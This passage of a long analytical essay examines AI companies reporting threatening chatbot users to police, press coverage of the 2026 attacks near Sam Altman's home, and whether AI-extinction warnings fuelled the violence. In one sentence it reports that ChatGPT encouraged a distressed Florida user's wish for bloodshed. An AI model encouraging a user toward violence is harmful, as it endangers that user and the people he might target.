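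According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the policy covers Free, Pro and Max accounts, but not business accounts or access through the developer interface. An employee who threatens someone through a company account could still be reported. The employer's contract with Anthropic governs that data, and the legal exception for emergencies would probably still apply.

None of these rules makes clear to users what would get them reported. Brinsa complained that Anthropic's policies set out what it may do, but not who decides, how fast or by what standard. If Anthropic published a precise standard, someone planning an attack could stay just below it. But it could publish examples without revealing much. For instance, it could say that it will normally report someone who names a target and claims to have a weapon, and will not report a novelist writing a murder scene.

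### The case for reporting early

The argument for telling the police before anyone has been hurt depends on five claims:

1. Some people who are planning violence reveal it to a chatbot.
2. The company sometimes knows something that nobody else does.
3. Its reviewers can pick out the dangerous users accurately enough.
4. The police can then reduce the danger without doing too much harm.
5. Missing an attack is so much worse than a false alarm that many false alarms are worth accepting.

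The first claim is well supported. Most of the attackers in the Secret Service study had hinted at their thinking to people close to them or in a diary, and many people now confide in chatbots in much the same way. The Florida man who blamed OpenAI for the loss of "Juliet" told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill Sam Altman.

The strongest evidence for the second is a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mother Jones (2026) reported that OpenAI staff had debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user, Jesse Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and the company banned the account without telling the police. Eight months later, on 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two family members, five children and an educator, and then died by suicide.

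A report might not have prevented this. Local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar, and eight months is a long time for officers to keep watching someone. But their earlier knowledge also strengthens the case for a report, because an officer who had already been to the house could see much more significance in a violent chat than a stranger in San Francisco would.

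The case also shows why "imminent" is a poor threshold on its own. People often plan attacks over months, and a company that waits until an attack is hours away will usually report it too late. A company could instead report a serious plan even if it has no date, and let the police decide how urgent it is.

The harm that police do depends heavily on how they respond. The visit in Namyangju must have been frightening and embarrassing, but it quickly cleared up the threat. The same visit could go much worse in the United States, where officers have more reason to expect a gun. Police in Florida shot and killed "Juliet's" admirer after his father called them for help. Futurism also warned that someone could impersonate another person and type threats to send police to the victim's door. An IP address is weak protection against this because it identifies a connection, not the person typing.

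As a gentler alternative, reviewers could ask police for a welfare check by officers trained in mental health, or the chatbot could direct a distressed user to a crisis line. Anthropic banned the user in the rifle case, and OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar. A ban may punish misuse, but it also stops the company from seeing what the user writes next, and the user can move to a rival's chatbot in minutes.

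### How often an accurate screen is wrong

The claim that reviewers can identify dangerous users is the weakest of the five because such users are so rare. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are dangerous. The company's screen catches 90 of them and, with an accuracy few real tests match, wrongly flags only about one in every 100,000 harmless users, or 1,000 people.

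Of the 1,090 people the screen has flagged, 90 are dangerous, or about 8%. If it wrongly flagged one harmless user in 10,000 instead, there would be about 10,000 false alarms, and less than 1% of the people flagged would be dangerous.

Human reviewers can make the reports more accurate, but the company may miss more dangerous people as a result. Suppose reviewers read all 1,090 conversations and correctly clear 900 of the harmless people, but wrongly clear 18 of the dangerous ones. The company would then report 172 people, of whom 72 (about 42%) are dangerous. It would miss 28 dangerous people instead of 10.

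Being right 8% of the time may be good enough. Before the screen, each user had a one in a million chance of being dangerous, and a flag makes that chance more than 80,000 times higher. Politely visiting 1,090 people would be justified to find 90 who might kill someone, but sending armed officers into 1,090 homes would not be, because some of those visits would end in a shooting. The right threshold for reporting users therefore depends on how the police will respond, which the company does not control.

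Nobody outside the labs knows what share of reports to the police concern harmless people. In the two known cases in which users threatened Anthropic, no evidence has emerged that either man was planning an attack. This is consistent with most reports being false alarms, but two cases that happened to reach the press cannot establish a rate. A false alarm also does not show that reviewers were careless, because they have good reason to worry when a man says he has a rifle and names a target.

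### The "pre-crime" criticism

Boguslaw called Anthropic's approach "pre-crime", a term from Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, in which police lock people up for murders they have not yet committed. The term is not Anthropic's, and the closest wording in the podcast is a security manager's stated goal of "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management".

"Pre-crime" is an unfair description of the rifle case. Anthropic cannot arrest anyone, and the police did not arrest the user. A bank or a school would also call the police about a man who claimed to have a gun and named the person he wanted to shoot. Making a threat can be a crime, so a company that reports one may be reporting a crime that has already happened. The protest alert only warned of possible disruption, as a traffic report does.

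Boguslaw's complaint about due process is stronger. Unlike a bank, a chatbot company stores millions of conversations that feel private, and it decides which to report by its own unpublished standard. A user might lose his account and be visited by police without seeing the evidence against him. When Anthropic is itself the target of a threat, it has an obvious reason to err on the side of calling the police. Its report about the Florida sheriff's office is some evidence that it also acts on threats to other people.

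Legal risk also pushes the companies toward reporting users. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Standard that an AI company faces significant liability if it stays silent and a crime follows. Common Dreams quotes his warning that as the companies become more hated, they will feel pressure to "over-disclose", knowing that some of the people they report should not be targets. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have sued OpenAI. Someone who gets a frightening police visit over a bad joke is much less likely to win damages, so a company takes a greater legal risk by missing an attack than by raising a false alarm.

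Reporting users could also do harm by discouraging people from confiding in chatbots. Someone with violent thoughts that he does not want to act on may find it useful to talk about them, but might keep quiet if he thought a reviewer would call the police. This could make violence more likely if the chatbot would have talked him out of it. However, ChatGPT encouraged the Florida man to want blood, and it is not known how often chatbots calm such people down.

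Boguslaw also argued that monitoring activists is at odds with Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its tools for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to use its products for predictive policing or to track someone's location without consent. Tech Times UK pointed out that there is no evidence anyone used Claude to watch the protest, since the alert came from Samdesk. An hour's warning about one march is also much less than mass surveillance. The charge of hypocrisy would be much more serious if Anthropic turned out to be keeping files on lawful campaigners.

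His most speculative worry is that the government will classify AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity, and then treat opponents of AI as extremists. He gave no example of this happening to a critic of AI. But a company's file on a campaigner would put her in more danger under such a government, which is a good reason not to create the file.

Anthropic and OpenAI could answer much of this criticism without helping an attacker. Each could publish how many users it reports each year, how many of those reports led to an arrest or medical help, and how soon it deletes the file on someone who turned out to be harmless. They could also tell a user about a report once the police agree that it is safe, and let the user challenge the account ban.

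## How journalists reported the incidents

Reporters covering these incidents had to decide, often within hours, whether to name a suspect, what to call him, whether to suggest a motive and whether to link one event to another. These decisions were hardest on 12 April 2026, when someone apparently fired a gun near Sam Altman's home two days after the firebomb attack. Several outlets reported it as a second attack on Altman, though they had little evidence that it was.

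### The gunfire of 12 April 2026

Police went to Altman's neighbourhood at 2:56 a.m. that Sunday to look into "possible shots fired", according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026). Investigators learned that a car carrying two people had driven past a residence at about that time. They traced the car, detained a woman and a man, and seized three guns from a home. Officers booked both into jail on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm. The department did not mention Altman, a target or a motive, and said the investigation was still open.

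Most of the other details came from an initial police report obtained by The San Francisco Standard. Fox News (2026), retelling that report, wrote that the car stopped near Altman's property at 1:40 a.m. and someone fired a shot from the passenger window. Security staff heard it, and a camera recorded the number plate. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's San Francisco home hit by drive-by shooting* added that the car had driven past once before. According to Engadget's *Two suspects have been arrested for allegedly shooting at Sam Altman's house* (2026), police had written that the passenger appeared to fire at one side of the property.

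Reporters therefore had some reason to suspect an attack. But California has a separate, more serious offence of shooting at an inhabited house, and police did not book either person for it. The offence they chose, negligent discharge, covers deliberately firing a gun in a grossly careless way that could hurt somebody, such as shooting into the air to impress a friend. The officers probably did not think they could show that the passenger had aimed at the house. They also found the pair nearby, so the two may have had an ordinary reason to be driving there.

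On Monday morning an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman and that there was no indication anyone was targeting his home. The company did not explain how it knew the first claim, which is the stronger of the two. It might have wanted to discourage imitators, but it had presumably spoken to the guards and the police. Police also found no link between the gunfire and Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the firebombing, although someone unconnected to him could still have shot at the house.

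The most likely explanation is a reckless shot unrelated to Altman. The shot was reportedly fired more than an hour before police responded. The Next Web (2026) wrote that officers were responding to gunfire at around 1:40 a.m., which hid the gap. No outlet appears to have explained the gap.

### How "possible shots" became a second attack

CBS News' *2 arrested after shots fired in San Francisco's Russian Hill neighborhood* was the most cautious report and did not mention Altman, though its headline omitted the police's word "possible". SFist (2026), a local news site, reported that the shooting happened "near" Altman's home and described the firebombing as separate.

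Other outlets went further. Engadget wrote in its headline that the suspects allegedly shot "at" the house, which is a claim about where they aimed. The Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026) made a claim about their purpose, although, according to the article, police had given no motive and had not mentioned Altman. "Allegedly" does not fix this, because police had not publicly accused anyone of targeting him.

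The Decoder wrote that someone had "apparently fired a shot at the property", but its headline said the home was "hit". Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO's home struck by gunfire, days after Molotov cocktail attack* (2026) attributed a similar claim to police. The police statement does not say that a bullet hit anything, though the programme may have had another police source. No outlet appears to have described any damage.

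Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (2026) also gave opposition to OpenAI as the motive, though nobody had published any evidence that either of the two people had an opinion about the company. Within about a day, a possible shot near a house was being reported as political violence.

Some of these writers had little time. The Washington Examiner published at 8:29 a.m. Eastern time on Monday, probably before OpenAI had commented. Engadget has less excuse, because it updated its article early on Tuesday with more about Moreno-Gama but did not add OpenAI's denial. The Next Web included the denial and noted that police had not confirmed a target. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* described the incident accurately in a single clause, as "a shooting near his property that the company said was unrelated".

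The idea of a second attack may also have influenced people whom reporters interviewed. A Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted did not mention the Sunday gunfire, but it quoted Agustín Covarrubias condemning "the attacks on Sam Altman's home". Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a charity that encourages people to work on the risks of AI. He may have misspoken, but he was talking on Monday, when many headlines described two attacks.

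### Arrests reported as charges, and no known outcome

Fox News and Engadget both wrote that the two people had been "charged" with negligent discharge, but police had said only that they were booked. Booking is how police record an arrest. Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, so someone who reads "charged" will reasonably assume that a prosecutor has reviewed the evidence and found it strong enough for court.

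Engadget made a worse mistake about Moreno-Gama, writing that he was charged with "murder" just after reporting that nobody had been injured. The San Francisco District Attorney had charged him with attempted murder. The error was still on the page in May.

As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public report of whether prosecutors in the gunfire case charged the pair, declined to charge them or dismissed the case. California generally requires police to bring someone in custody before a judge within about two days, not counting Sundays and holidays. Prosecutors therefore probably decided that week whether to file charges or let the two go, although they could still have filed later. A reporter could probably have learned the outcome by calling the District Attorney's office.

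Most of the outlets named both people, because police had published their names. Even if prosecutors dropped the matter, an employer who searches for either name will find articles linking that person to an attack on Altman. The names did little to help readers understand what had happened. An outlet could have reported the arrests and ages, then added names if prosecutors filed charges.

Reporters also revealed details of Altman's home. Several named the streets beside it, and Fox News published two photographs of it. The document that police allegedly found on Moreno-Gama contained addresses of people in the industry, so editors had good reason to leave out such details.

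### Whether to name Sam Kirchner

WIRED chose not to name Kirchner when it reported the OpenAI lockdown on 21 November 2025. It knew who he was and had tried to contact him, but it replaced his name with a bracketed blank when quoting the company's message to staff. This was sensible because the allegations came from a leak and a police radio call, police had not replied to WIRED's questions, and Kirchner had not given his side.

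WIRED did not name him, but it mentioned that he had posted that morning about leaving Stop AI and quoted him from one of the group's old press releases. Anyone could have identified him by searching for the quotation. Withholding his name mainly protected him from casual readers and kept the article from appearing in search results for his name.

Stop AI named him the next day. It said it had already taken steps to notify security staff at the largest AI companies and was issuing the statement to inform "any other potentially affected parties". OpenAI had already sent its employees three photographs of him. Smaller companies might have needed a public announcement even though the largest did not, and anyone who had seen the missing man could now report it. Stop AI also had an interest in publicly separating itself from him before anything worse happened.

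Naming him was defensible, since people who knew him thought he might hurt himself or someone else. Once his name was public, other outlets had little reason to withhold it, but they could have made clear that he was missing and that nobody had charged him with threatening OpenAI.

Mission Local was similarly careful on the morning of the firebomb attack. It obtained a photograph of the suspect that police had emailed to officers across the department, and blurred his face because nobody had confirmed his identity. Police did not immediately name Moreno-Gama either, though local outlets soon did. By the evening of 13 April he faced state and federal charges, which made the case for naming him much stronger.

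### Leaked messages, police radio and a crime app

WIRED's report on the lockdown relied on leaked Slack messages, police radio, and Citizen, an app that alerts people to nearby emergencies. OpenAI had not provided a statement when WIRED published. Without the leaks and the app, the public would probably have learned of the lockdown later, and perhaps only from OpenAI.

But such messages often contain unverified claims. On the police recording, an officer or dispatcher alleged that the man "may have purchased weapons" and intended to target more OpenAI offices, but the callers had reportedly said only that he was threatening to buy weapons.

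The claim that OpenAI had received a threat also grew stronger as news outlets repeated it. OpenAI told staff that Kirchner had "expressed interest" in harming employees, and nobody has shown that he sent the company anything. WIRED wrote that the company had "purportedly received" a threat. Futurism reported in its headline, without that qualifier, that the office had locked down after a "violent threat".

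Citizen's data also listed the 911 call under an address near OpenAI's offices, and readers could easily mistake that address for a place where someone had seen the suspect.

In April, court documents showed smaller errors in the news coverage. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that the attack happened at about 4 a.m. and that the suspect arrived at OpenAI less than an hour later, but the criminal complaint gives the times as about 3:37 and 5 a.m. They also described the main federal charge as damage and destruction of property, while Bloomberg Government correctly reported that the charge was for an attempt.

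### "Doomer", "activist" and "attacker"

Fortune published Lozano and Oyekanmi's article under a headline that called Moreno-Gama "a 20-year-old AI doomer". The article does not use the word "doomer" and, citing court documents, describes him as "opposed to artificial intelligence". Editors usually write headlines, so the reporters may not have chosen the label.

The next day, Bloomberg Government ran the headline "Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says". It attributed the claim about the man's health to his lawyers, but calling him the "attacker" treated his guilt as settled when he had not yet entered a plea. Fortune's headline called him "accused" but presented the hostile label as a fact, so it was not entirely fair to him either.

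The contrast does not prove that the two outlets disagreed about him, because Bloomberg Government had new information. Fortune published its article on Monday evening, when The Washington Post could not yet establish whether he had a lawyer, and his public defender first spoke to reporters on Tuesday. But a reader who saw only Fortune's headline would have learned about his beliefs but not his health, and might have thought worse of everyone who shares those beliefs. Readers might have concluded that his beliefs were irrelevant if they saw only Bloomberg Government's headline.

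Headlines about Kirchner varied just as much. Futurism described an "Anti-AI Activist on the Run", while Briefly wrote of a "Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance". The first suggests a manhunt and the second a search for a missing person, and police and friends were looking for him for both reasons. Both headlines accurately called him an activist, though the word could mislead readers who did not know that Stop AI had expelled him.

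The Washington Post was more careful with labels and sources. It used "doomers" only in a quotation from a White House adviser and explained whom he meant. It described a Substack account as "using Moreno-Gama's name" and reported that an FBI official, asked about the account, said investigators still had work to do on it. SFist first described posts as "attributed to" Moreno-Gama, but in the next sentence it stated as fact that he had published several essays.

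### Suggesting a motive by placing events side by side

Lozano and Oyekanmi, Fox News and SFist all mentioned that the firebombing came days after The New Yorker published a critical investigation of Altman. None of them said the article prompted the attack, but many readers will have connected the two.

The article is unlikely to have motivated Moreno-Gama, given the dates. SFist reported that it was published on Monday 6 April, the same day he checked into a San Francisco hotel after travelling from Texas. He could have read it that morning and bought a ticket, but he had probably already planned the trip. The published extracts from his alleged document discuss human extinction and AI executives, and do not mention the magazine.

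SFist's report on the gunfire went much further in this direction. Roughly half of it covered complaints about OpenAI and Altman, including a Florida investigation into ChatGPT's possible role in a mass shooting and a dead acquaintance's harsh judgement of Altman's character. The report gave several reasons why someone might hate Altman, although the two people it was about may never have thought about him.

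### Disclosed interests

The Washington Post quoted an OpenAI spokesperson and immediately afterward disclosed that it has a content partnership with the company. The deal, announced in 2025, lets ChatGPT show summaries of the newspaper's articles with links to them. This gives the Post a commercial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

There is no clear sign that the Post's deal with OpenAI affected its article. The Post noted that AI executives, including Altman, have warned of mass destruction, and it quoted critics of the industry. It also left out the Sunday gunfire, although including it would have made Altman look more threatened. WIRED's owner, Condé Nast, also signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024, and WIRED still published leaked OpenAI messages.

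The Platformer column disclosed near the top that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. The column criticised OpenAI for opposing AI laws while Altman called for calm, but did not mention Anthropic's lobbying. That could reflect bias, but the column was about Altman's statement, and it also quoted alarming language from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The relationship was more directly relevant to another item in the same newsletter, about an OpenAI memo accusing Anthropic of inflating its annualised revenue by $8 billion. The newsletter said that both companies' accounting methods are allowed, that OpenAI's is more conservative, and that it could not verify the figure. Readers who know about the fiancé can judge whether this coverage seems fair.

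### From single suspects to a "backlash"

In November 2025, WIRED reported on a case involving one man and one office, with a short paragraph on earlier protests. By July 2026, reporters were using individual cases as examples of public anger at AI. The Wall Street Journal described threats across the industry, and PetaPixel wrote in a headline that the "backlash toward AI" was getting violent.

The coverage shifted gradually, as journalists had begun reporting the wider story within days of the firebombing. The Washington Post used the word "backlash" in its headline about the attack, and the article linked the firebombing to a shooting days earlier at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. Platformer reported that someone had fired 13 rounds and left a note reading "no data centers".

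The note is evidence that the shooting was connected to AI. Nobody has found such evidence for the gunfire near Altman's home. Even so, the Post said that police had not shared details of a suspect or motive. Platformer was less cautious, writing that the perpetrators of the week's violence "seem too disturbed" to see that it would achieve nothing. Police had not publicly identified the gunman, so nobody could know the gunman's mental state.

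Linking the cases can help readers notice a real trend, and police records gave the Journal a better basis for linking them in July than a few days of coincidences had provided in April. But "backlash" covers people with very different complaints. The Post reported that most Americans' pessimism about AI comes from immediate worries such as automation at work, and that residents near data centres object to noise and power bills. Moreno-Gama, by contrast, allegedly feared human extinction.

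The word also drew in people with no known complaint about AI. PetaPixel's article, for example, included the man in Anthropic's lobby.

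## Whether warnings about AI are to blame

On 12 April 2026, two days after the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote on X that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Critics of the AI safety movement had said much the same about Sam Kirchner. Their argument has four premises:

1. The suspects feared that AI would cause human extinction.
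2. They got that fear from the AI safety movement.
3. Such warnings foreseeably move some people to violence.
4. The people who give the warnings therefore share the blame, or should at least change their language.

Someone can accept that the warnings played a part in the attack and still deny that those who gave them are to blame.

### The argument in its supporters' words

Krishnan, who is also a technology investor, made the accusation most bluntly. In another post, he called the attack "the logical outcome" of the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, are two of the best-known people warning that AI could cause human extinction.

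Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who wrote the Techdirt essay on Kirchner, made a fuller case before the attack. In December 2024 she asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber". A year later she argued that talk of imminent doom could radicalise vulnerable people, because the stress of expecting an apocalypse wears them down and almost any sacrifice seems small compared with extinction. She does not accuse the movement's leaders of calling for violence. She told Goldman that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was "never advocating violence, but is raising the stakes about doom".

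Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* made a more philosophical version of the argument, saying the movement had "no logical ceiling on justified action". On this view, if extinction is worse than any other harm, almost anything that prevents it seems permissible, and a believer who only signs petitions looks inconsistent.

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins was milder when she announced the state charges, asking the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" in discussions of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. She did not name a group in the quoted remarks, which could apply equally to AI executives.

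Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences", Fortune (2026) reported. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on making AI reflect human values, publicly objected that it was bad to lump all critics together as "doomers". He later said he had read Lehane's full remarks and had a better opinion of them, according to Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*.

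### Which suspects feared extinction

Kirchner told an interviewer, "Our primary concern is extinction," and said on a podcast in 2024 that a criminal record would not matter if everyone was about to die.

The evidence about Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the firebombing, is nearly as good. The document police allegedly found on him refers to "our impending extinction". Posts attributed to him called AI development "a race to the grave", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*. His lawyer claims he was psychotic at the time of the attack, but he could still have had this fear.

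The argument applies to few of the other incidents. The strangers who alarmed Anthropic's staff had personal grievances or unknown motives, and nobody has published evidence that the two people arrested over the 12 April gunfire had any view on AI. Dossier nevertheless counted the gunfire as a second attempt on Altman's home and said in its headline that the movement's followers were "acting on it". Without the gunfire, the case against the movement rests on one attack and on one man who disappeared and is not known to have attacked a lab.

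### An expelled founder and a forum user

Kirchner helped found Stop AI, spoke for it and took part in its blockades. He and the group influenced each other. After expelling him, Stop AI could not plausibly have acted as if it had no connection to him, and it did not try to, since it warned the police and the labs about him.

Moreno-Gama's connection to PauseAI was much weaker. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined its public Discord chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. He had no role in the group, attended no events, joined no campaigns and received no support from it. PauseAI has an interest in minimising the connection, but no outlet appears to have contradicted its account.

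He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. On 3 December 2025 he posted, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone urging people to phone their senators might have written the same thing, though it looks ominous now. PauseAI said that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. Its moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous, but the group did not say which.

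Moreno-Gama was more open about violence elsewhere. According to Duffy, he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, *The Last Invention*. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who as of April 2026 was accused of murdering Brian Thompson of UnitedHealthcare. Several months before the attack, Moreno-Gama also joined Stop AI's public forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says he got a firm yes and never posted there again.

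If Stop AI's account is right, even the more confrontational group would not discuss violence with him. This is some evidence that the movement did not encourage him. It also shows that a forum rule can do little, because he could go elsewhere.

Some commentators misleadingly called him a "PauseAI activist". He was a member of the public who used PauseAI's chat server, and he was much less involved with the group than Kirchner was with Stop AI.

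### What the groups said and changed

PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". On the day of the attack, the head of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" (*FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home*, 2026).

PauseAI also banned Moreno-Gama from its server. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was routine after a ban, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them. To its credit, PauseAI disclosed this itself. But a group that warns of extinction and is open to anyone should already have had a rule about keeping messages from someone accused of violence.

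The group was premature in calling the attack the work of "a lone individual". Maxwell reported that in June San Francisco police were still looking into whether the attacker had had help. Nothing connects PauseAI with the woman the police were trying to identify.

Stop AI said that it had removed its two founders in 2025 after "provocative statements regarding violence", but it had been slow to act on at least one such statement. Techdirt reported that one of the founders, Guido Reichstadter, wrote in September 2024 that if AI developers were treated with precautions proportionate to the danger they posed, "many would have a bullet put through their head". The next month, a Stop AI organiser insisted in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that the group was nonviolent and refused to work with any activist who planned otherwise. Yet Reichstadter was still chaining OpenAI's doors for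 the group in February 2025. His colleagues may have thought he was only being dramatic, and he has no known record of violence. But a newcomer to Stop AI could have read the post as a founder's approval of killing.

Neither group appears to have announced a new rule since the attack. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* forbids threats and deliberate intimidation, but there is no sign that the attack prompted the ban. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told Duffy that the group would "double down on what we've always done", meaning peaceful and lawful campaigning.

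After Kirchner disappeared, John Sherman, an ally who had interviewed him, took down that podcast episode and a documentary about Stop AI that had been viewed about 60,000 times. This keeps the material from new viewers but also makes it harder for outsiders to judge what the movement was saying.

PauseAI's leaders seem to think that attacks hurt their movement, though critics might suspect that the groups privately welcome the attention. Fournes worried that more violence would damage the movement's image, and Elmore complained of "being really smeared" while she was preparing for meetings with members of Congress. *You can't trust violence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by an advocate who had phoned AI companies to warn them about Kirchner, predicts that attacks would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. However, Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford,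 told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made the moderate parts of a movement more credible.

### Where the fear came from

The safety movement very probably contributed to both men's fear. Kirchner spent more than a year among people who talked constantly about extinction. Moreno-Gama was on PauseAI's server for about two years and reportedly read Yudkowsky.

People often join a forum about a danger because they are already afraid of it. Moreno-Gama's messages show that he was interested in PauseAI, but they don't show that it made him afraid. Weiss-Blatt studied some of his Discord posts and concluded that he had gone through "a long radicalization process" shaped by warnings of extinction. The eWeek article also said his tone hardened over time, which fits her account but would also fit a developing mental illness. His parents said his mental health problems were recent. His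 complete messages, in order, would be better evidence than the extracts reporters have chosen.

Casey Newton, who wrote the Platformer column on the attack, objected instead that the heads of the AI labs had been making the same warnings for a decade. In 2015 Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon". Newton concluded that the public's dislike of AI was "co-created by the people building the systems". Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* answered Lehane similarly, quoting Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world".

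Altman's own public warnings seriously weaken the claim that the fear came from the movement. A young man in Texas could have learned from newspaper interviews with Altman that AI might kill everyone, without ever visiting a campaigners' forum. Anyone who blames Yudkowsky for spreading the idea has to explain why Altman is not also to blame.

Executives who warn about AI usually add that their company is working to make it safe, so a listener who believes both claims may want the company to succeed. Activists who give the same warning say the company must be stopped, which is more likely to make its leaders look like enemies. But a warning can be more enraging when it comes from the person building the dangerous thing and getting rich from it.

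Moreno-Gama also seems to have taken the idea of killing a chief executive at least partly from outside the movement. His talk of "Luigi-ing" refers to the Thompson case, which was about health insurance. Some people who cheered the attack online had other complaints too. One Reddit user Duffy quoted was angry that AI was turning "what it means to be human" into a commodity.

### Altman's blog post and later remarks

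Altman responded on the afternoon of the attack with a blog post and a photograph of his husband and their toddler. He hoped the picture would discourage the next person from throwing a firebomb at their house, "no matter what they think about me", the Associated Press reported. He wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified and that the democratic process had to remain more powerful than companies. He admitted past mistakes and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

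In the widely quoted passages of his response to the attack on his home, Sam Altman complained about the press and did not blame the AI safety movement. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reported that he called a recent New Yorker profile of him "incendiary". He also wrote that he had underestimated the power of words. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* took him to mean that the profile and the attack were connected.

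Altman soon withdrew the word "incendiary", saying in a reply quoted by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief that it was a bad choice and that he had had a tough day. He was right to withdraw it, because the profile dealt largely with whether he was honest and came out too late to be a likely motive for Moreno-Gama's trip. Reporters also should not stop investigating one of the most powerful people in technology because a reader might attack him.

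Altman returned to the subject on a podcast, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), published on 21 April, where he appeared with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He reportedly criticised Anthropic's rhetoric about the dangers of AI, but Core Memory posted the recording without a transcript, so second-hand accounts of the criticism deserve some caution. The episode notes list Anthropic and its new Mythos model among the topics. According to the notes, he also spoke briefly about the days after "the attacks on his home", in the plural, although OpenAI had said that the gunfire was unrelated to him.

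In a memo the same month, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear", restriction and rule by a small elite, according to Platformer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replied that OpenAI's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so each has a commercial reason to call the other irresponsible. Anthropic may also benefit from describing its models as dangerous, because that makes them sound powerful. These motives don't show whether a warning is accurate. Anthropic had said that Mythos could find serious security flaws in every major operating system. If that was true, software companies needed to know, even if the claim was also useful as advertising.

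### Whether such warnings foreseeably lead to violence

Weiss-Blatt's early prediction is evidence that violence was foreseeable in a general sense. If millions of people hear that a few companies may kill everyone, it is not surprising that one of them eventually attacks a company. The campaign against abortion is a good comparison. Many Americans believe that abortion kills children, and very few of them have ever hurt anybody, but anti-abortion extremists have murdered at least 11 people since 1993. *You can't trust violence* suggests that movements usually turn violent in response to violent repression, but acknowledges the abortion clinic bombings as a counterexample. The suggestion also fits the cases of Kirchner and Moreno-Gama badly, since nobody has reported that either of them suffered such repression.

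It is much harder to predict which listener will become violent. Abrams (2026) argued in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that expecting an apocalypse can make people more willing to take extreme action, and gave Islamic State as an example. But the article also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anybody over it. Fear of the end of the world must either contribute very little to violence or lead to it only when combined with something else, such as illness, isolation or a group that approves of killing.

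Abrams and Weiss-Blatt also point to the Zizians, a cult-like group that grew out of circles worried about AI and is linked to six deaths. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the people its members are accused of killing include a landlord and a border patrol agent but no AI developers, and the group had many unusual beliefs besides its fear of AI.

Other writers blame politics more than rhetoric. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, people have repeatedly attacked a technology when they thought it did concentrated harm, saw no institution that would help them, and could identify somebody responsible. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. Newton listed AI laws that OpenAI had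 lobbied against, and Wright noted that Brockman had given $50 million to a political group that opposes AI regulation.

This explanation fits Kirchner fairly well, since he had reportedly complained that nonviolence was not working and that the movement was too slow. It has less support in Moreno-Gama's case, because the published extracts from the document he allegedly wrote do not mention lobbying or failed laws. Wright acknowledged that he was speculating about the attacker's mind. He saw no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight in explaining the attack than the impression that rich people were keeping those arguments out of politics. He held neither Yudkowsky nor Brockman morally responsible.

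### Whether fear of extinction justifies violence

Prominent people in the movement have given at least two reasons why someone who expects extinction should go no further than petitions. Dossier incorrectly claims that they have never explained this.

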